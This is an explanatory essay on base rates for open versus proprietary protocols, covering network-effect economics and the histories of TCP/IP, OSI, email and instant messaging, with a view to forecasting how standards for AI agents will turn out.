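# How often open protocols have beaten proprietary ones, and what the record predicts for AI agent standards

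## What counts as an open protocol, a win and a base rate

A protocol is a set of rules for how separate systems format and exchange messages. The internet, card payments, text messages and the link between a phone and its headset all run on protocols. A protocol is open if anyone may read its specification and implement it without permission or a fee. A proprietary protocol has an owner who can refuse to let others use it or connect to the systems that run it. Open and proprietary protocols have competed for the same uses since the 1970s.

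AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools and other systems, have revived interest in how contests between open and proprietary protocols ended. Agents need protocols too, and companies have published open ones, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. People who build agents often say that open protocols win, and they point to the internet, whose core protocols, TCP/IP, are open. One example can't show how often open protocols win, so testing the claim requires deciding what counts as open, what counts as winning, and which other contests to include.

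A protocol fixes the format and order of the messages that machines exchange. Email, for example, uses the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The sender's mail server connects to the recipient's mail server and gives its own name. It then sends the sender's address, the recipient's address and the text, in that order, and marks the end of the text with a line containing only a full stop. At each step the receiving server returns a three-digit code, such as 250 for acceptance or 550 for refusal, since SMTP does not require it to accept any particular email. The exchange works even if the two servers have different owners, hardware and software, because the programmers on both sides followed the same specification.

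### Five things that can be open or closed

People define "open" to suit themselves, so every side in a dispute can claim to support openness. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, observed that the word tends to mean different things to different groups: to users, that rival systems can compete; to platform owners, that outsiders can supply add-ons; to standards professionals, that an accredited body has given its approval; and to open-source programmers, that the code is free.

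Five questions help show how open a protocol is. Can anyone read the specification? Can anyone get working code? Does the licence let anyone use both without paying or asking permission? Who has change control, the power to decide what the next version says? Is there open network entry, meaning that anyone can run their own service and reach all existing users without a dominant operator's consent?

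The answers often differ for the same protocol. The case histories in Thaler and Aboba (2008), *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, give examples for the first four questions. SSH, a protocol for logging in securely to a distant computer, had open code before it had an open specification. The early web had a public specification, but at first only academic users had open access to browser source code. Network address translation (NAT), which lets all the devices in a house share one internet address, had a public specification and free code before patents surfaced. The developers of TACACS+, a protocol that network equipment uses to check who may log in, eventually published both the specification and the code but kept control over changes.

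The open chat network Matrix shows that adopting another network's technology does not guarantee entry to that network. Its developers adopted the encryption algorithm of the messaging app Signal, partly in the hope of connecting the two networks one day. Signal's project lead declined, according to the Matrix project's *on privacy versus freedom* (2020), so Matrix could not reach Signal's users.

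Network entry is also the hardest of the five to judge, because it comes in degrees. Email is federated, meaning that independently run servers exchange messages so that users of one can reach users of another. Anyone may set up a mail server, but Nottingham (2023), in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, points out that each large mail operator has its own methods for spotting spam, and that a small operator has little recourse if a large one rejects its mail. Nottingham argues more broadly that decentralised standards may be necessary to prevent control from becoming concentrated but are not sufficient, because many of the causes of concentration are not technical.

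Whether a protocol is open depends only on its specification and licence. Open protocols differ in their code, in who controls changes and in who can join the network, and the record needs a separate entry for each of these.

### Networks of 70 and 30 users

Economists say a system has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join, as a telephone network does. The effect can also be indirect, as when a popular make of computer attracts more software. A system's installed base is the users and equipment already committed to it. Switching costs are what a user gives up by moving to another system, including money, time and contacts.

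Suppose that one messaging network has 70 users and another has 30, with no link between them. A user of the large network can reach 69 people and a user of the small one 29. If the two networks connect, everyone can reach 99. Each user of the large network gains 30 contacts and each user of the small one gains 70, so both groups gain 2,100 in total. But the owners compete for the next customer, who before the connection would find 70 people on one network and 30 on the other. If a contact is worth a cent a month, the owner of the large network can charge up to 40 cents a month more than its rival. After the connection, both networks offer the same 100 people, so the large one can no longer charge more for its size.

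Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, gave this reasoning a mathematical form. In their model a buyer will pay up to $r + v(y)$, where $r$ is the buyer's basic liking for the product, $y$ is the expected size of its network and $v(y)$ is the value of a network of that size. Two firms with prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ can both make sales only if

$$p_1 - v(y_1) = p_2 - v(y_2),$$

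so the gap in price equals the gap in network value. Compatibility makes $y$ the same for both firms and closes the gap. If all products are compatible, the model has a single equilibrium, in which the firms share the market equally. The market is also larger than it would be with any lesser degree of compatibility.

The owner of the large network therefore has to weigh a big share of a smaller market against an equal share of a bigger one. In the model's units, a firm's price equals its sales, so its profit is the square of its sales. A firm with sales of 70 therefore gains from compatibility only if the whole market grows from 100 to more than 140, even before counting the cost of making the products compatible. The firm with sales of 30 gains from any growth. Katz and Shapiro concluded that firms with large networks or strong reputations will tend to oppose compatibility, even where society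 would benefit, and that small firms will tend to favour it, even in some cases where it would leave society worse off. They also found that, when products are incompatible, the same costs and the same buyers can support several outcomes, from equal shares to a monopoly. Buyers' expectations determine which one occurs, because buyers who expect a firm to dominate will pay more for its product, which makes it dominant.

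Much depends on who can make the connection. Katz and Shapiro contrasted a joint standard, which any participating firm can veto, with an adapter, which one firm can build alone. An adapter between networks is called a gateway, and it translates between protocols so that users of one can reach users of another. The small firm has more reason to build one than the large firm, which may spend money to block it. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Atari, which developed a converter so that its customers could play games written for Nintendo's console. Nintendo blocked it by asserting its rights in an encryption chip inside each game.

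Users have their own remedy, multi-homing, which means using several competing systems at once, as shops do when they accept several payment cards. It helps users of the small network more, because each gains 70 contacts by also joining the large one, while a user of the large network gains 30 by joining the small one.

Connections also vary in quality, and a large firm may prefer a bad one to none. *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* (Crémer, Rey and Tirole, 1999) studies the companies that carry internet traffic over long distances. A poor link reduces demand for both companies because each can offer less, but it hurts the smaller company's customers more, which gives the larger company an advantage. When two companies differ in size, the larger one wants the poorer link and can impose it, because a good link requires both to cooperate. When four companies are equal in size, none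 has a reason to degrade its links. Multi-homing by existing customers makes degradation more attractive to a dominant company, since fewer people lose contact when the link gets worse. The three economists had advised GTE, one of those carriers, on the merger of two others, WorldCom and MCI.

Later models find fewer cases in which a leader gains by resisting compatibility. *Interconnection Incentives of a Large Network Facing Multiple Rivals* extends the analysis to any number of competitors and finds that a leader needs more than half of the installed base before it can profit from degrading its connections with rivals. Even then, degradation may be unprofitable or may drive the market to a rival. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) found that firms with installed bases of similar size will choose compatibility as long as network effects are not too strong. If one firm pulls ahead and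 cuts the link, the smaller firm lowers its prices to win back enough customers to make compatibility attractive again. One would therefore expect a leader to resist compatibility when the market is split 70/30, but not when it is split 50/50.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that when firms have incomplete information, an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard even though a better one is available. They called this "excess inertia". It cannot happen if the firms have complete information and the same preferences. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, extended the analysis to industries with an installed base. When users switch gradually, the early ones lose the most from incompatibility. The first of the 70 to leave for an empty new network gives up 69 contacts, while the last gives up none. The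 opposite error, "excess momentum", is also possible, because a move to the new standard strands the people who stay with the old one. A temporary price cut by the incumbent can keep a newcomer out for good, and announcing a product before its release can determine whether the new standard is adopted.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this body of work. They argue that ownership and contracts can take care of many so-called network externalities, and that other economists have modelled the concept badly and applied it where it does not belong. The evidence is too thin to settle the dispute. Farrell and Simcoe note that researchers cannot assign early leads at random and observe which technology wins. The models are useful for deciding where to look, but finding out which protocols won requires actual cases.

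### Four ways a contest can end

A contest is a period in which an open and a proprietary protocol competed for the same use. It can have four outcomes:

- Open win: most of the use runs on an open protocol, and no single firm or body controls access, defaults or changes.
- Proprietary win: most of the use runs on a protocol whose owner can refuse its use or refuse connection.
- Hybrid outcome: an open specification or open code prevails, while one firm or body controls access, defaults or changes.
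- No adoption: neither protocol comes into wide use.

A standards committee that any affected party may join does not count as a controlling body. Without the hybrid category, supporters of open and proprietary protocols would claim the same cases. For example, a company might give away the code of an operating system but control the app store that makes the system worth having. Even if the code is widely used, the company still decides who can offer apps in the store.

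Thaler and Aboba list three signs that a protocol has failed: no mainstream implementations, no deployment and no use. Because every new protocol shows all three, Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before judging an average one. MCP was still short of that range when it turned two in November 2026.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. If open protocols had won six contests out of ten, the base rate of an open win would be 60 per cent. A forecaster would start from that figure when predicting an eleventh contest, then adjust it for how that contest differed from the earlier ones.

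A base rate depends on which past cases a forecaster judges comparable. This set is called the reference class, and two careful people may choose different ones. Suppose that five of those ten imaginary contests were about linking computers, and open protocols won all five, while the other five were about consumer apps, and open protocols won one. Someone who thinks that AI agents resemble computer networks would start at 100 per cent, while someone who thinks that they resemble consumer apps would start at 20 per cent, though both counted correctly. With only ten cases, reclassifying one open win as a hybrid outcome would also lower the overall rate from 60 to 50 per cent. Memory can bias the choice of cases too, because the internet is famous and the protocols that found no users are mostly forgotten.

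A contest between two open protocols does not belong in the count, because an open protocol is certain to win whether openness helps, hurts or makes no difference. For example, HTTP, the protocol of the web, overtook FTP, an older protocol for transferring files, but both had public specifications, so the result is not evidence about the effect of openness. We may still learn something from it about simplicity or timing. Contests between two proprietary formats don't count for the same reason.

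### Seven conditions to check

An overall win rate does not explain why open protocols won some contests and lost others. Management scholars have long lists of possible reasons. In *Success factors for standards during the technology life cycle*, van de Kaa and de Vries (2025) used the judgement of three academic experts to weight 23 factors, among them brand reputation, pricing and timing of entry. They found that the installed base and the supply of complementary goods become more important as a contest goes on. A list like that suits a manager with a product to sell, but a historical count works better with a shorter one, limited to conditions that an outsider can establish from the record. Even seven yes-or-no conditions allow 128 combinations, far more than the number of contests available. A count can therefore show which conditions tended to accompany which outcome, but it cannot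 isolate the effect of any one condition.

1. Benefit to lone adopters. Did the first organisations to adopt the protocol gain anything before others followed? Engineers call this property incremental deployability. A household that installs NAT benefits at once. Inter-domain multicast, a method of sending one stream to many receivers across the internet, needed support from every router along the way.
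2. Free working code. Could anyone obtain and run a working implementation while the contest was still going on?
3. The largest firm's interest in connecting. Did the firm with the most users stand to gain or lose from a link to the others? Its share of the installed base is the first thing to look up.
4. Control of identity and contacts. Who issued the names or numbers by which users found one another, and could a user who left take them along? Nottingham notes that two people who want to chat typically need a third party to find each other, even if their messages then travel directly.
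5. Need for central handling of fraud and abuse. Did the use attract more spam, theft or deception than separate operators could deal with on their own? Card processing, which a few specialised organisations dominate, is one of Nottingham's examples.
6. Public money or mandate. Did a government pay for the protocol, buy products that used it, or require it? Farrell and Simcoe's examples run from American purchasing rules that favour voluntary consensus standards to the regulator that moved American broadcasters from analogue to digital television.
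7. Pace of change. How quickly did users come to expect new features, and how quickly could each side revise its protocol? Signal's *The ecosystem is moving* makes the case that federated services stand still while centralised ones keep improving, and cites WhatsApp, which brought end-to-end encryption to more than a billion users with one software update. Signal runs a centralised service and has an interest in the answer.

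## TCP/IP, OSI and the computer makers' own networks

TCP/IP won two contests at roughly the same time. It beat the computer industry's proprietary suites: Systems Network Architecture (SNA) from IBM, DECnet from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and IPX from Novell, which sold software for office networks. It also beat Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of international standards that governments and most large computer companies backed in the 1980s.

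The fight with OSI was noisier, but it can't show whether openness helps, because nobody owned OSI either. OSI falls slightly short of the definition of an open protocol because its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), charged for paper copies of the standards, but no company could stop another from implementing it.

### What TCP and IP each do

IP, the Internet Protocol, handles addresses and routes. A sending computer divides its data into packets and labels each with the sender's and recipient's addresses. Routers, the machines that join networks together, read the label and pass the packet toward its destination. Packets may take different paths, and IP does not guarantee that they arrive in order or at all. TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, corrects for this on the sending and receiving computers. The sender numbers the data, the receiver acknowledges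 what has arrived, and the sender resends whatever goes unacknowledged. The receiving program gets one continuous stream of data in its original order.

IP requires so little of the networks beneath it that it can run across very different ones, as its designers needed it to. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), started a network called the ARPANET in 1969. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), the ARPANET's original protocol assumed a single uniform network and could not cope with the radio and satellite networks that the agency built in the 1970s. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published a design for linking these networks in 1974. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol, and contractors had to run TCP/IP to stay connected.

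By then they could get TCP/IP software free. DARPA paid to have TCP/IP included in BSD, the University of California's version of Unix, in 1981, and for Sun Microsystems to distribute the source code in 1982, according to *Data Communications Strategy* (Mulvenna and Boland, 1996), an assessment published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Defense Department also hired contractors to write versions for IBM's operating systems, according to *The Department of Defense* (History of Computer Communications). The internet grew from 235 computers in May 1982 to 56,000 in October 1988, according to the same history.

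### Against IBM, DEC and Novell

IBM introduced SNA in 1974, and it was the dominant protocol in large companies for decades, according to the Computer History Museum. In a message that Partridge (2023) quotes in *Installed base momentum*, the network engineer Jack Haverty recalled that around 1990 hundreds of thousands of computers ran on SNA, DECnet and similar suites, while TCP was a small player used mostly by universities and research groups. From a simple reading of network effects, one would have expected TCP to stay small.

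But each proprietary suite mainly served its owner's equipment, so a company that had bought from several makers ended up with several networks that could not exchange data. General Motors, for example, had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers with largely incompatible machines. IBM's large installed base did not help such a buyer reach a computer made by DEC. The French network designer Louis Pouzin wrote in 1991 that it was easier and quicker either to build a uniform network on a proprietary design or to connect mixed systems with TCP products.

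Buyers could also add TCP/IP without removing anything. Cisco, which made routers, printed a T-shirt listing the protocols its products carried, and a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Why did TCP win?* copied out the list. It has 20 entries, including TCP/IP, DECnet, IPX, SNA and OSI. A company could therefore run TCP/IP beside IBM's SNA (an example of multi-homing) for as long as it liked. IBM had good reason to resist compatibility, as Katz and Shapiro's model predicts for a firm with a large network, but it could not block this arrangement because the customer owned the building, the cables and the router.

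The computer makers were slow to give up their own protocols. DEC began moving DECnet from its own protocols to OSI in 1987. Novell, which led the market for PC networks, offered TCP/IP as an add-on in 1993, but it was hard to set up and manage, according to OS/2 Museum's *NetWare Pure IP on DOS*. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that Novell expected TCP/IP to replace IPX eventually but still considered IPX superior. In 1998 Novell released NetWare 5, which could run on TCP/IP alone. Boyer (1998), in *NetWare 5 Knows No Limits*, told customers that they could keep their IPX applications unmodified. Microsoft removed IPX from Windows in 2007, according to Sauer (2023) in *Installed base momentum*.

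IBM and Cisco were still competing over SNA in the mid-1990s. In January 1996 Mulvenna and Boland wrote that users were to a large extent still locked into proprietary systems, a situation "not entirely unpleasing to their vendors". Fifteen years passed between the ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP and NetWare 5, and someone who judged the contest after five or even ten years would have concluded that the computer makers were winning. The open protocol eventually won. No firm controls TCP/IP, and anyone may take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains it.

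### How OSI was made

OSI and TCP/IP came from the same circle of people. In 1972 American, British and French researchers formed a group to agree on an international design for sending packets between networks. They wanted datagrams, packets that travel independently, as in IP. Telephone companies and IBM preferred virtual circuits, which set up a fixed path first, as a telephone call does. In 1975 the researchers submitted a proposal to the CCITT, the telephone companies' international standards body, which rejected it as risky and untested. Cerf resigned as the group's chairman and went to work at ARPA. Many of the others regrouped at ISO, which set up a committee for OSI in 1977 at the suggestion of the British computer industry.

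The historian Andrew Russell tells this story in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013). The committee's chairman, Charles Bachman, divided networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, so that separate groups could write standards for each. Every standard had to pass through four stages, from working draft to international standard. Delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting in 1978, and all had market interests to protect. IBM's representatives steered the discussion to suit IBM. John Day, an American delegate, recalled that they played the other delegates "like a violin". The dispute between datagrams and virtual circuits never ended, so the committee put both into the standard.

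OSI accumulated options this way throughout. Mulvenna and Boland mention five permitted classes of transport protocol, at the layer that corresponds to TCP. Two products that followed the standard could still fail to communicate because their makers had chosen different options. Regional workshops therefore had to write additional documents, called profiles, that specified which options to use. A standard could take five years or more before the workshops even began, and nobody was building implementations during that time to test whether it worked.

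The IETF, which first met in January 1986 with 21 people, put its drafts online for anyone to read and expected proposals to come with working software. It made decisions by "rough consensus" rather than formal votes. Dave Crocker, who helped to run the IETF in the early 1990s, defines this in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026) as strongly dominant agreement, meaning that a minority could object to a proposal but not block it. He says that OSI required unanimity. Mulvenna and Boland describe a slightly different process, with formal ballots followed by meetings to resolve the objections, but it slowed the work about as much.

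The phrase comes from a talk that David Clark gave to the IETF in July 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Clark was speaking during a revolt inside the IETF, though the phrase is usually repeated as a boast about beating OSI. The internet was running short of addresses, and its senior board had favoured a replacement for IP that came from OSI. In Russell's account, hundreds of engineers howled in protest at the heresy and threw out their leaders. Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to Russell's article, calls this a gross mischaracterisation. Crocker wrote that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being chosen, and that people were angry because the board had picked it before the engineers had finished comparing the candidates. Clark's slides, which Bmann Consulting's *Rough Consensus And Running Code* reproduces,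 fit Crocker's version fairly well. In them, Clark calls OSI the standards elephant of yesterday and says that today's is "right here".

Russell and Crocker disagree about whether OSI or the internet had the more open process because they are describing different things. Russell holds that OSI was more open, since any interested party had the right to take part, whereas the internet's designers worked within a small community of ARPA contractors. Crocker says that participation in OSI was tightly constrained and its documents cost money, while anyone could join the internet's work from about 1987. ISO admitted only national standards organisations as members, so every country and industry could be represented in OSI, but individual engineers found it hard to take part. The IETF welcomed individuals, most of them North American, and so had fewer interests to reconcile.

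### Governments ordered OSI and ran TCP/IP

The US government had paid for TCP/IP, but in the 1980s it decided to replace it. The Defense Department used TCP, while the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) was promoting OSI. In 1983 they asked the National Research Council to compare TCP with TP-4, its OSI equivalent. The council's committee included employees of IBM, DEC, Honeywell and Control Data. Its report, *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks* (1985), found the two protocols functionally equivalent but acknowledged that no large system was yet running TP-4.

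A majority of the committee recommended adopting TP-4 immediately as a second standard and moving towards using it alone. A minority wanted a demonstration of up to eighteen months first. The majority's reasons were financial. The committee estimated that commercial products would save the department 30 to 80 per cent, and it assumed that the market would produce them for OSI. The department's investment in TCP networks was due to grow by 50 to 100 per cent within eighteen months, so delay would make the conversion more expensive. The committee understood the problem of the installed base but was wrong about which protocol the market would supply.

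Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, accepted the recommendation with the reservation that nobody was selling the OSI products yet. In 1987 he still planned to make OSI the department's only mandatory suite two years after it became a federal standard. That year the Corporation for Open Systems, an industry body that promoted and tested OSI, chose TCP/IP for its own office network. Its computers came from Sun, which did not support OSI, according to *The NBS in Action* from History of Computer Communications.

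The federal standard was the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP, a selection from OSI's many options. The government adopted it on 15 February 1989 and began enforcing it on 15 August 1990. The *GOSIP Overview*, a guide for managers from the early 1990s, said that companies would need conforming products to compete for $22.5 billion of federal spending in 1992, and that nine other governments had their own profiles. It also acknowledged that certified products were few and immature.

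NIST had worded the rule to apply when agencies were "acquiring" network products, so they remained free to choose what they ran. Russell, quoted in Auerbach's *GOSIP & compliance* (2022), explains that many network administrators used this freedom to keep running TCP/IP, which they knew and could easily get. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported in 1994 that most of the OSI technology bought under the rule had stayed in its wrapping. The report cited unnamed observers and gave no count, so it is better evidence of OSI's reputation than of how much went unopened.

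In the autumn of 1993 NIST appointed a panel of nine officials to review the policy. Their draft report, released in January 1994, drew 81 comments. American organisations favoured it by two to one and foreign ones opposed it by three to one, according to NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides* (1994), which Milo Medin, a panel member, presented to the IETF. Medin, who openly favoured TCP/IP, also told the IETF that the battle had long been over and that proprietary systems, not OSI, were and remained the real "enemy". The final report, in May 1994, concluded that no single suite met all the government's needs and that agencies should choose on technical and market grounds. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), a notice of 15 May 1995, removed the requirement to specify GOSIP and listed the IETF's standards beside ISO's as acceptable choices.

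### Why OSI lost

Russell blames OSI's failure on its openness. He argues that letting everyone in brought incompatible aims and deliberate obstruction to the committee, which produced standards that were late and too large. The people who had promoted OSI in government largely agree. Mulvenna, who had helped to run the government's OSI programme, wrote with Boland that the need to win agreement had made the standards too complex, and that one of them, for remote terminals, was "dead on arrival". According to Crocker, engineers on both sides brought long lists of requirements, but OSI tried to meet every requirement on any list, while the internet's designers tried to meet only those on every list. If five companies each want ten features, and the only overlap is three features they all want, OSI's approach produces a design with 38 features and the internet's produces one with three. People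 can use and improve the smaller design while the committee is still writing the larger one.

OSI's delay explains why there was an opening for another protocol, but not why TCP/IP filled it. One possible reason is that TCP/IP's code was free. Marc Levilion, an IBM engineer in France, told Russell that the choice was between something free that you just had to load and something more complete and elaborate, but expensive. Bowling (2019) goes further and credits TCP/IP's success to BSD Unix rather than to the protocol's own merits.

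Noel Chiappa, another early internet engineer, rejects that. He calls Russell's history accurate but too occupied with the standards process (Chiappa, 2013, in *OSI*). He argues that users didn't care how a committee worked; they wanted to reach other people, and many people were already on the internet. This is convincing for OSI, which hardly anyone ever used, but not for SNA and IPX, which had far more users than TCP/IP around 1990 and lost anyway. In their case, the number of different kinds of machine a protocol could reach mattered more than its number of users.

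TCP/IP and OSI both had public money, but it went to different things. The American government paid for TCP/IP code, for the ARPANET and then, through the National Science Foundation, for regional networks and a national backbone. For OSI it paid for test laboratories and committee work, and relied on a purchasing rule, GOSIP, to get products made. ARPA's 1983 order succeeded because the software was ready and anyone who ignored the order lost their connection. Agencies could ignore the spirit of GOSIP without losing anything, because their TCP/IP networks kept working.

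Russell also argues that public funding shielded the internet's designers from commercial and international politics. Crocker replies that central funding did not mean central decisions, and that even under ARPA the daily work depended on agreement among very independent people. Both can be true, because the funding limited who took part but the participants still had to persuade one another.

These explanations mostly describe one sequence, in which public money produced free code, the code attracted users, and OSI's slowness gave TCP/IP a decade to gain more of them. With a single case, nobody can say whether TCP/IP would still have won if one of these steps had been missing. OSI may even have helped. Crocker sold both suites in the late 1980s, and about a quarter of his customers were in Europe, where support for OSI was strongest. Those customers, including ISO itself, asked for help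 moving from OSI to TCP. Crocker says OSI created the demand that TCP/IP satisfied. Years of government pressure had taught buyers to ask for networks that no vendor owned, and had persuaded DEC to give up its own protocols.

### Email

Email went through the same two contests. The open rival to SMTP, the internet's mail protocol, was X.400, OSI's mail standard, which appeared in 1984. X.400 could do more. Its 1988 version let recipients verify who had sent a message and that nobody had altered it, and a later addition gave senders proof of delivery, which mattered for invoices and payments. Internet mail carried only plain text until an extension called MIME added attachments.

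X.400 also reflected the telephone companies' outlook by requiring an address to name the carrier that handled the recipient's mail. Crocker recalls that some people's business cards therefore listed several very long addresses that differed only in the carrier. An internet email address names the organisation instead, so the organisation can change its supplier without telling anyone.

By the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees working on OSI were using internet mail for their own work, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Mulvenna and Boland report that by 1996 basic internet mail was more widely used than any other messaging technology, open or proprietary. But they expected X.400 to keep gaining users, and the Defense Department had just ordered a new X.400 system for all its messages. They recommended gateways for everyone else, so that an agency could choose SMTP and still reach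 X.400 users.

MCI Mail and CompuServe were closed commercial services that sold mailboxes in the 1980s, from which people could write mainly to other customers of the same service. Both opened gateways to internet mail in 1989, and America Online did so in the early 1990s. A gateway was attractive to each service because it let customers reach universities, companies and the customers of any other connected service. However, the service could then no longer charge extra for the size of its own network. No service was large enough to do better by staying out, and each one that joined gave the rest more reason to connect.

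The open protocol won here too, though less firmly than TCP/IP did. The specification is still open, and no single firm controls access. But hosting has since become concentrated in a few large operators, especially Google and Microsoft, and joining the network now depends on their goodwill.

### The seven conditions

TCP/IP was useful even to an organisation that adopted it alone. Mulvenna and Boland observed that it spread rapidly to private networks with no link to the internet, where it connected an organisation's own machines. Fraud and abuse were a minor concern while the users were mostly academics who trusted one another. TCP/IP was already well established by November 1988, when a self-copying program caused the first major shock by disabling more than 6,000 computers.

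IP is very hard to revise. The IETF defined a new version, IPv6, in the mid-1990s, but in 2013 it carried only about 1 per cent of internet traffic. The slow pace of change mattered less than it might have because users got new features from applications such as the web, which anyone could add without altering the protocols underneath.

| Condition | TCP/IP against SNA, DECnet and IPX | Internet mail against closed services |
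|---|---|---|
| Benefit to lone adopters | Yes: it linked one organisation's mixed machines | Yes: each gateway gave a service's customers more people to write to |
| Free working code | Yes, in BSD Unix from 1981 | Yes: Unix systems included SMTP |
| Largest firm's interest in connecting | Against: IBM profited from SNA, but could not stop customers adding TCP/IP | In favour: no closed service was large enough to gain by staying out |
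| Control of identity and contacts | No computer maker controlled internet addresses | Organisations with their own domain could keep their addresses; customers of closed services could not |
| Need for central handling of abuse | Low | Low at first, high since spam became common |
| Public money or mandate | Money for code and networks; purchasing rules favoured OSI until 1995 | Much the same, with a military order for X.400 |
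| Pace of change | Slow, but new features came from applications | Slow, with extensions such as MIME |

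## Instant messaging

America Online (AOL) opened its email to the internet in the early 1990s but kept its instant messaging closed. By early 1999 it owned the only two sizable instant messaging services, and it kept shutting rivals out of them that summer, as Katz and Shapiro's model would predict. Open protocols then lost to proprietary ones in instant messaging twice, first on desktop computers and then on phones.

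### AOL and its rivals

Instant messaging services in the 1990s let people who were online at the same time exchange short texts, and showed users which of their friends were online. Both functions relied on a live list of user names, and users could only message people on their own service's list. AOL's services, ICQ and AOL Instant Messenger (AIM), had about 150 million registered users by late 2000, according to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). AOL carried almost five times as many instant messages a day as emails.

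Microsoft launched MSN Messenger in July 1999, which also let people with an AIM account message their AIM friends. AOL blocked it. For a time, AOL would break the connection by morning and Microsoft would fix it by evening, according to Engadget's *Here's how Microsoft tried to win the early instant messaging wars* (2014). AOL ended the contest by exploiting a buffer overflow in its own program, a bug that allowed incoming data to run as code. David Auerbach, one of Microsoft's engineers, recalls in *Chat Wars* (2014) that AOL's server began sending machine code, which at first looked like gibberish. AOL could then identify Microsoft's program because it didn't send back the short reply that the genuine AIM program did. Internet News reported in *Microsoft Concedes to AOL in Messaging War* that Microsoft gave up with version 2.0 and accused AOL of putting its own customers at risk.

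AOL also blocked Yahoo and Prodigy. When an IETF working group asked it to open the service, AOL replied that independent internet providers could reach AIM's 43 million users if they signed a co-branding deal, according to Internet News' *Messenger Wars Continue Between Microsoft, AOL*. EarthLink, MindSpring and Novell made deals, while Microsoft refused one. AOL told the FCC it was protecting its customers' privacy and security, but the deals suggest it also wanted to choose its partners and set the terms.

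The FCC could intervene when AOL merged with Time Warner, which owned cable networks. It approved the merger in January 2001 but barred AOL from offering new video features through instant messaging on Time Warner's cable lines until AOL passed one of three tests. AOL could adopt a standard for connecting servers from the IETF or a similar body, sign a contract to connect with one significant competitor and then two more within 180 days, or show that the market had changed so much that the restriction no longer served the public. The restriction did not cover ordinary text messaging, the kind people mostly used, so AOL could keep that closed.

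AOL chose the third test. Its share of users had fallen from 100 per cent in June 1999 to 61.5 per cent in December 2000 and 58.5 per cent in February 2003, while Microsoft and Yahoo had about 20 per cent each. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) removed the condition, reasoning that the leader's share would be growing if the market were heading for monopoly. The telephone company BellSouth objected that a fifth of AOL's users also used another service because AOL would not connect, and that this inflated its competitors' shares. The FCC took this overlap as a sign that customers were not locked in. Two commissioners dissented, arguing that AOL's share had only "eroded slightly" in more than two years.

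The condition can't have caused most of AOL's decline, which happened before the condition existed. AOL lost the market without any order to connect to other services, and it shut down AIM in 2017. Microsoft and Yahoo, which were similar in size, linked their services in 2006, as Chen and colleagues' model suggests such firms will. But the services that replaced all three were also closed.

### How XMPP works

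An open alternative was available for almost all of this time. Jeremie Miller, an American programmer, announced Jabber in January 1999 and gave away the server code. The IETF published the protocol in 2004 as the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP). It resembles email, except that connections stay open and servers also exchange news of who is online:

1. Ana has an account at example.org, so her address is ana@example.org. Her program logs in to that server and keeps the connection open.
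2. She writes to ben@example.net. Her server takes the part after the @ sign and looks up which machine handles XMPP for that domain.
3. Her server connects to Ben's. Ben's server checks that the caller really belongs to example.org, either from a certificate or by making its own connection to example.org.
4. Ben's server delivers the message to a device on which he is online, or stores it until he returns.
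5. If Ben has agreed to show Ana his status, his server notifies hers whenever he comes online or leaves.

Most other features, including group chat and file transfer, come from optional extensions that a given program or server may not support. Anyone with a domain name can run a server and join the XMPP network. However, XMPP users could reach only people whose services had joined, and the big desktop services had not.

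XMPP's best chance came when Google launched Google Talk on it in August 2005 and opened the service to other servers in January 2006. Gmail users could then chat with people on servers run by universities or individuals. Microsoft and Yahoo did not join. In May 2013 Google introduced a replacement, Hangouts, which did not connect to other servers. Larry Page, Google's chief executive, complained that week that Microsoft had just linked its mail service to Google's chat without offering the reverse. Google had also begun to restrict invitations from outside servers because of spam. In May 2014 many XMPP operators began requiring encrypted links between servers. Google Talk did not support these, so it lost most of its remaining connections.

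Google opened its service when it was a small entrant with much to gain from reaching other networks' users, and closed it when it had hundreds of millions of its own. That fits the theory, though spam and the wish to add features may have mattered as much. Most of the people whom other XMPP users could no longer reach had joined through Google, which weakens the case sometimes made by XMPP supporters that Google is to blame for the protocol's decline.

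From 2010 to 2015, Facebook ran a gateway that let people log in to its chat from any XMPP program, but people on other XMPP servers could not message Facebook users.

WhatsApp, which started in 2009, took free XMPP server software, altered the protocol to use less data and never connected its servers to anyone else's. This counts as a proprietary win because people on other XMPP services could not message WhatsApp users, even though WhatsApp had built on XMPP's open specification and code.

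### Phones and address books

Phone apps solved the problem of finding friends by using the address book already on people's phones. A new user lets WhatsApp read it, the app sends the numbers to WhatsApp's servers, and the servers return those that belong to registered users. Someone with 100 contacts, 60 of whom use WhatsApp, can message any of the 60 within a minute of installing it.

A phone number is easier to keep than an XMPP address. An XMPP address contains the name of the user's server, so users who leave the server lose the address unless they own the domain. They can usually take a phone number to another phone company, and they can use it to join many apps. In this respect, closed apps that identified users by phone number gave them more freedom than the federated XMPP network did.

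Apple's iMessage, introduced in 2011, had the further advantage that even its first user could reach anyone who could receive a text message (SMS). It shares an app with SMS and switches to it when the recipient has no iPhone.

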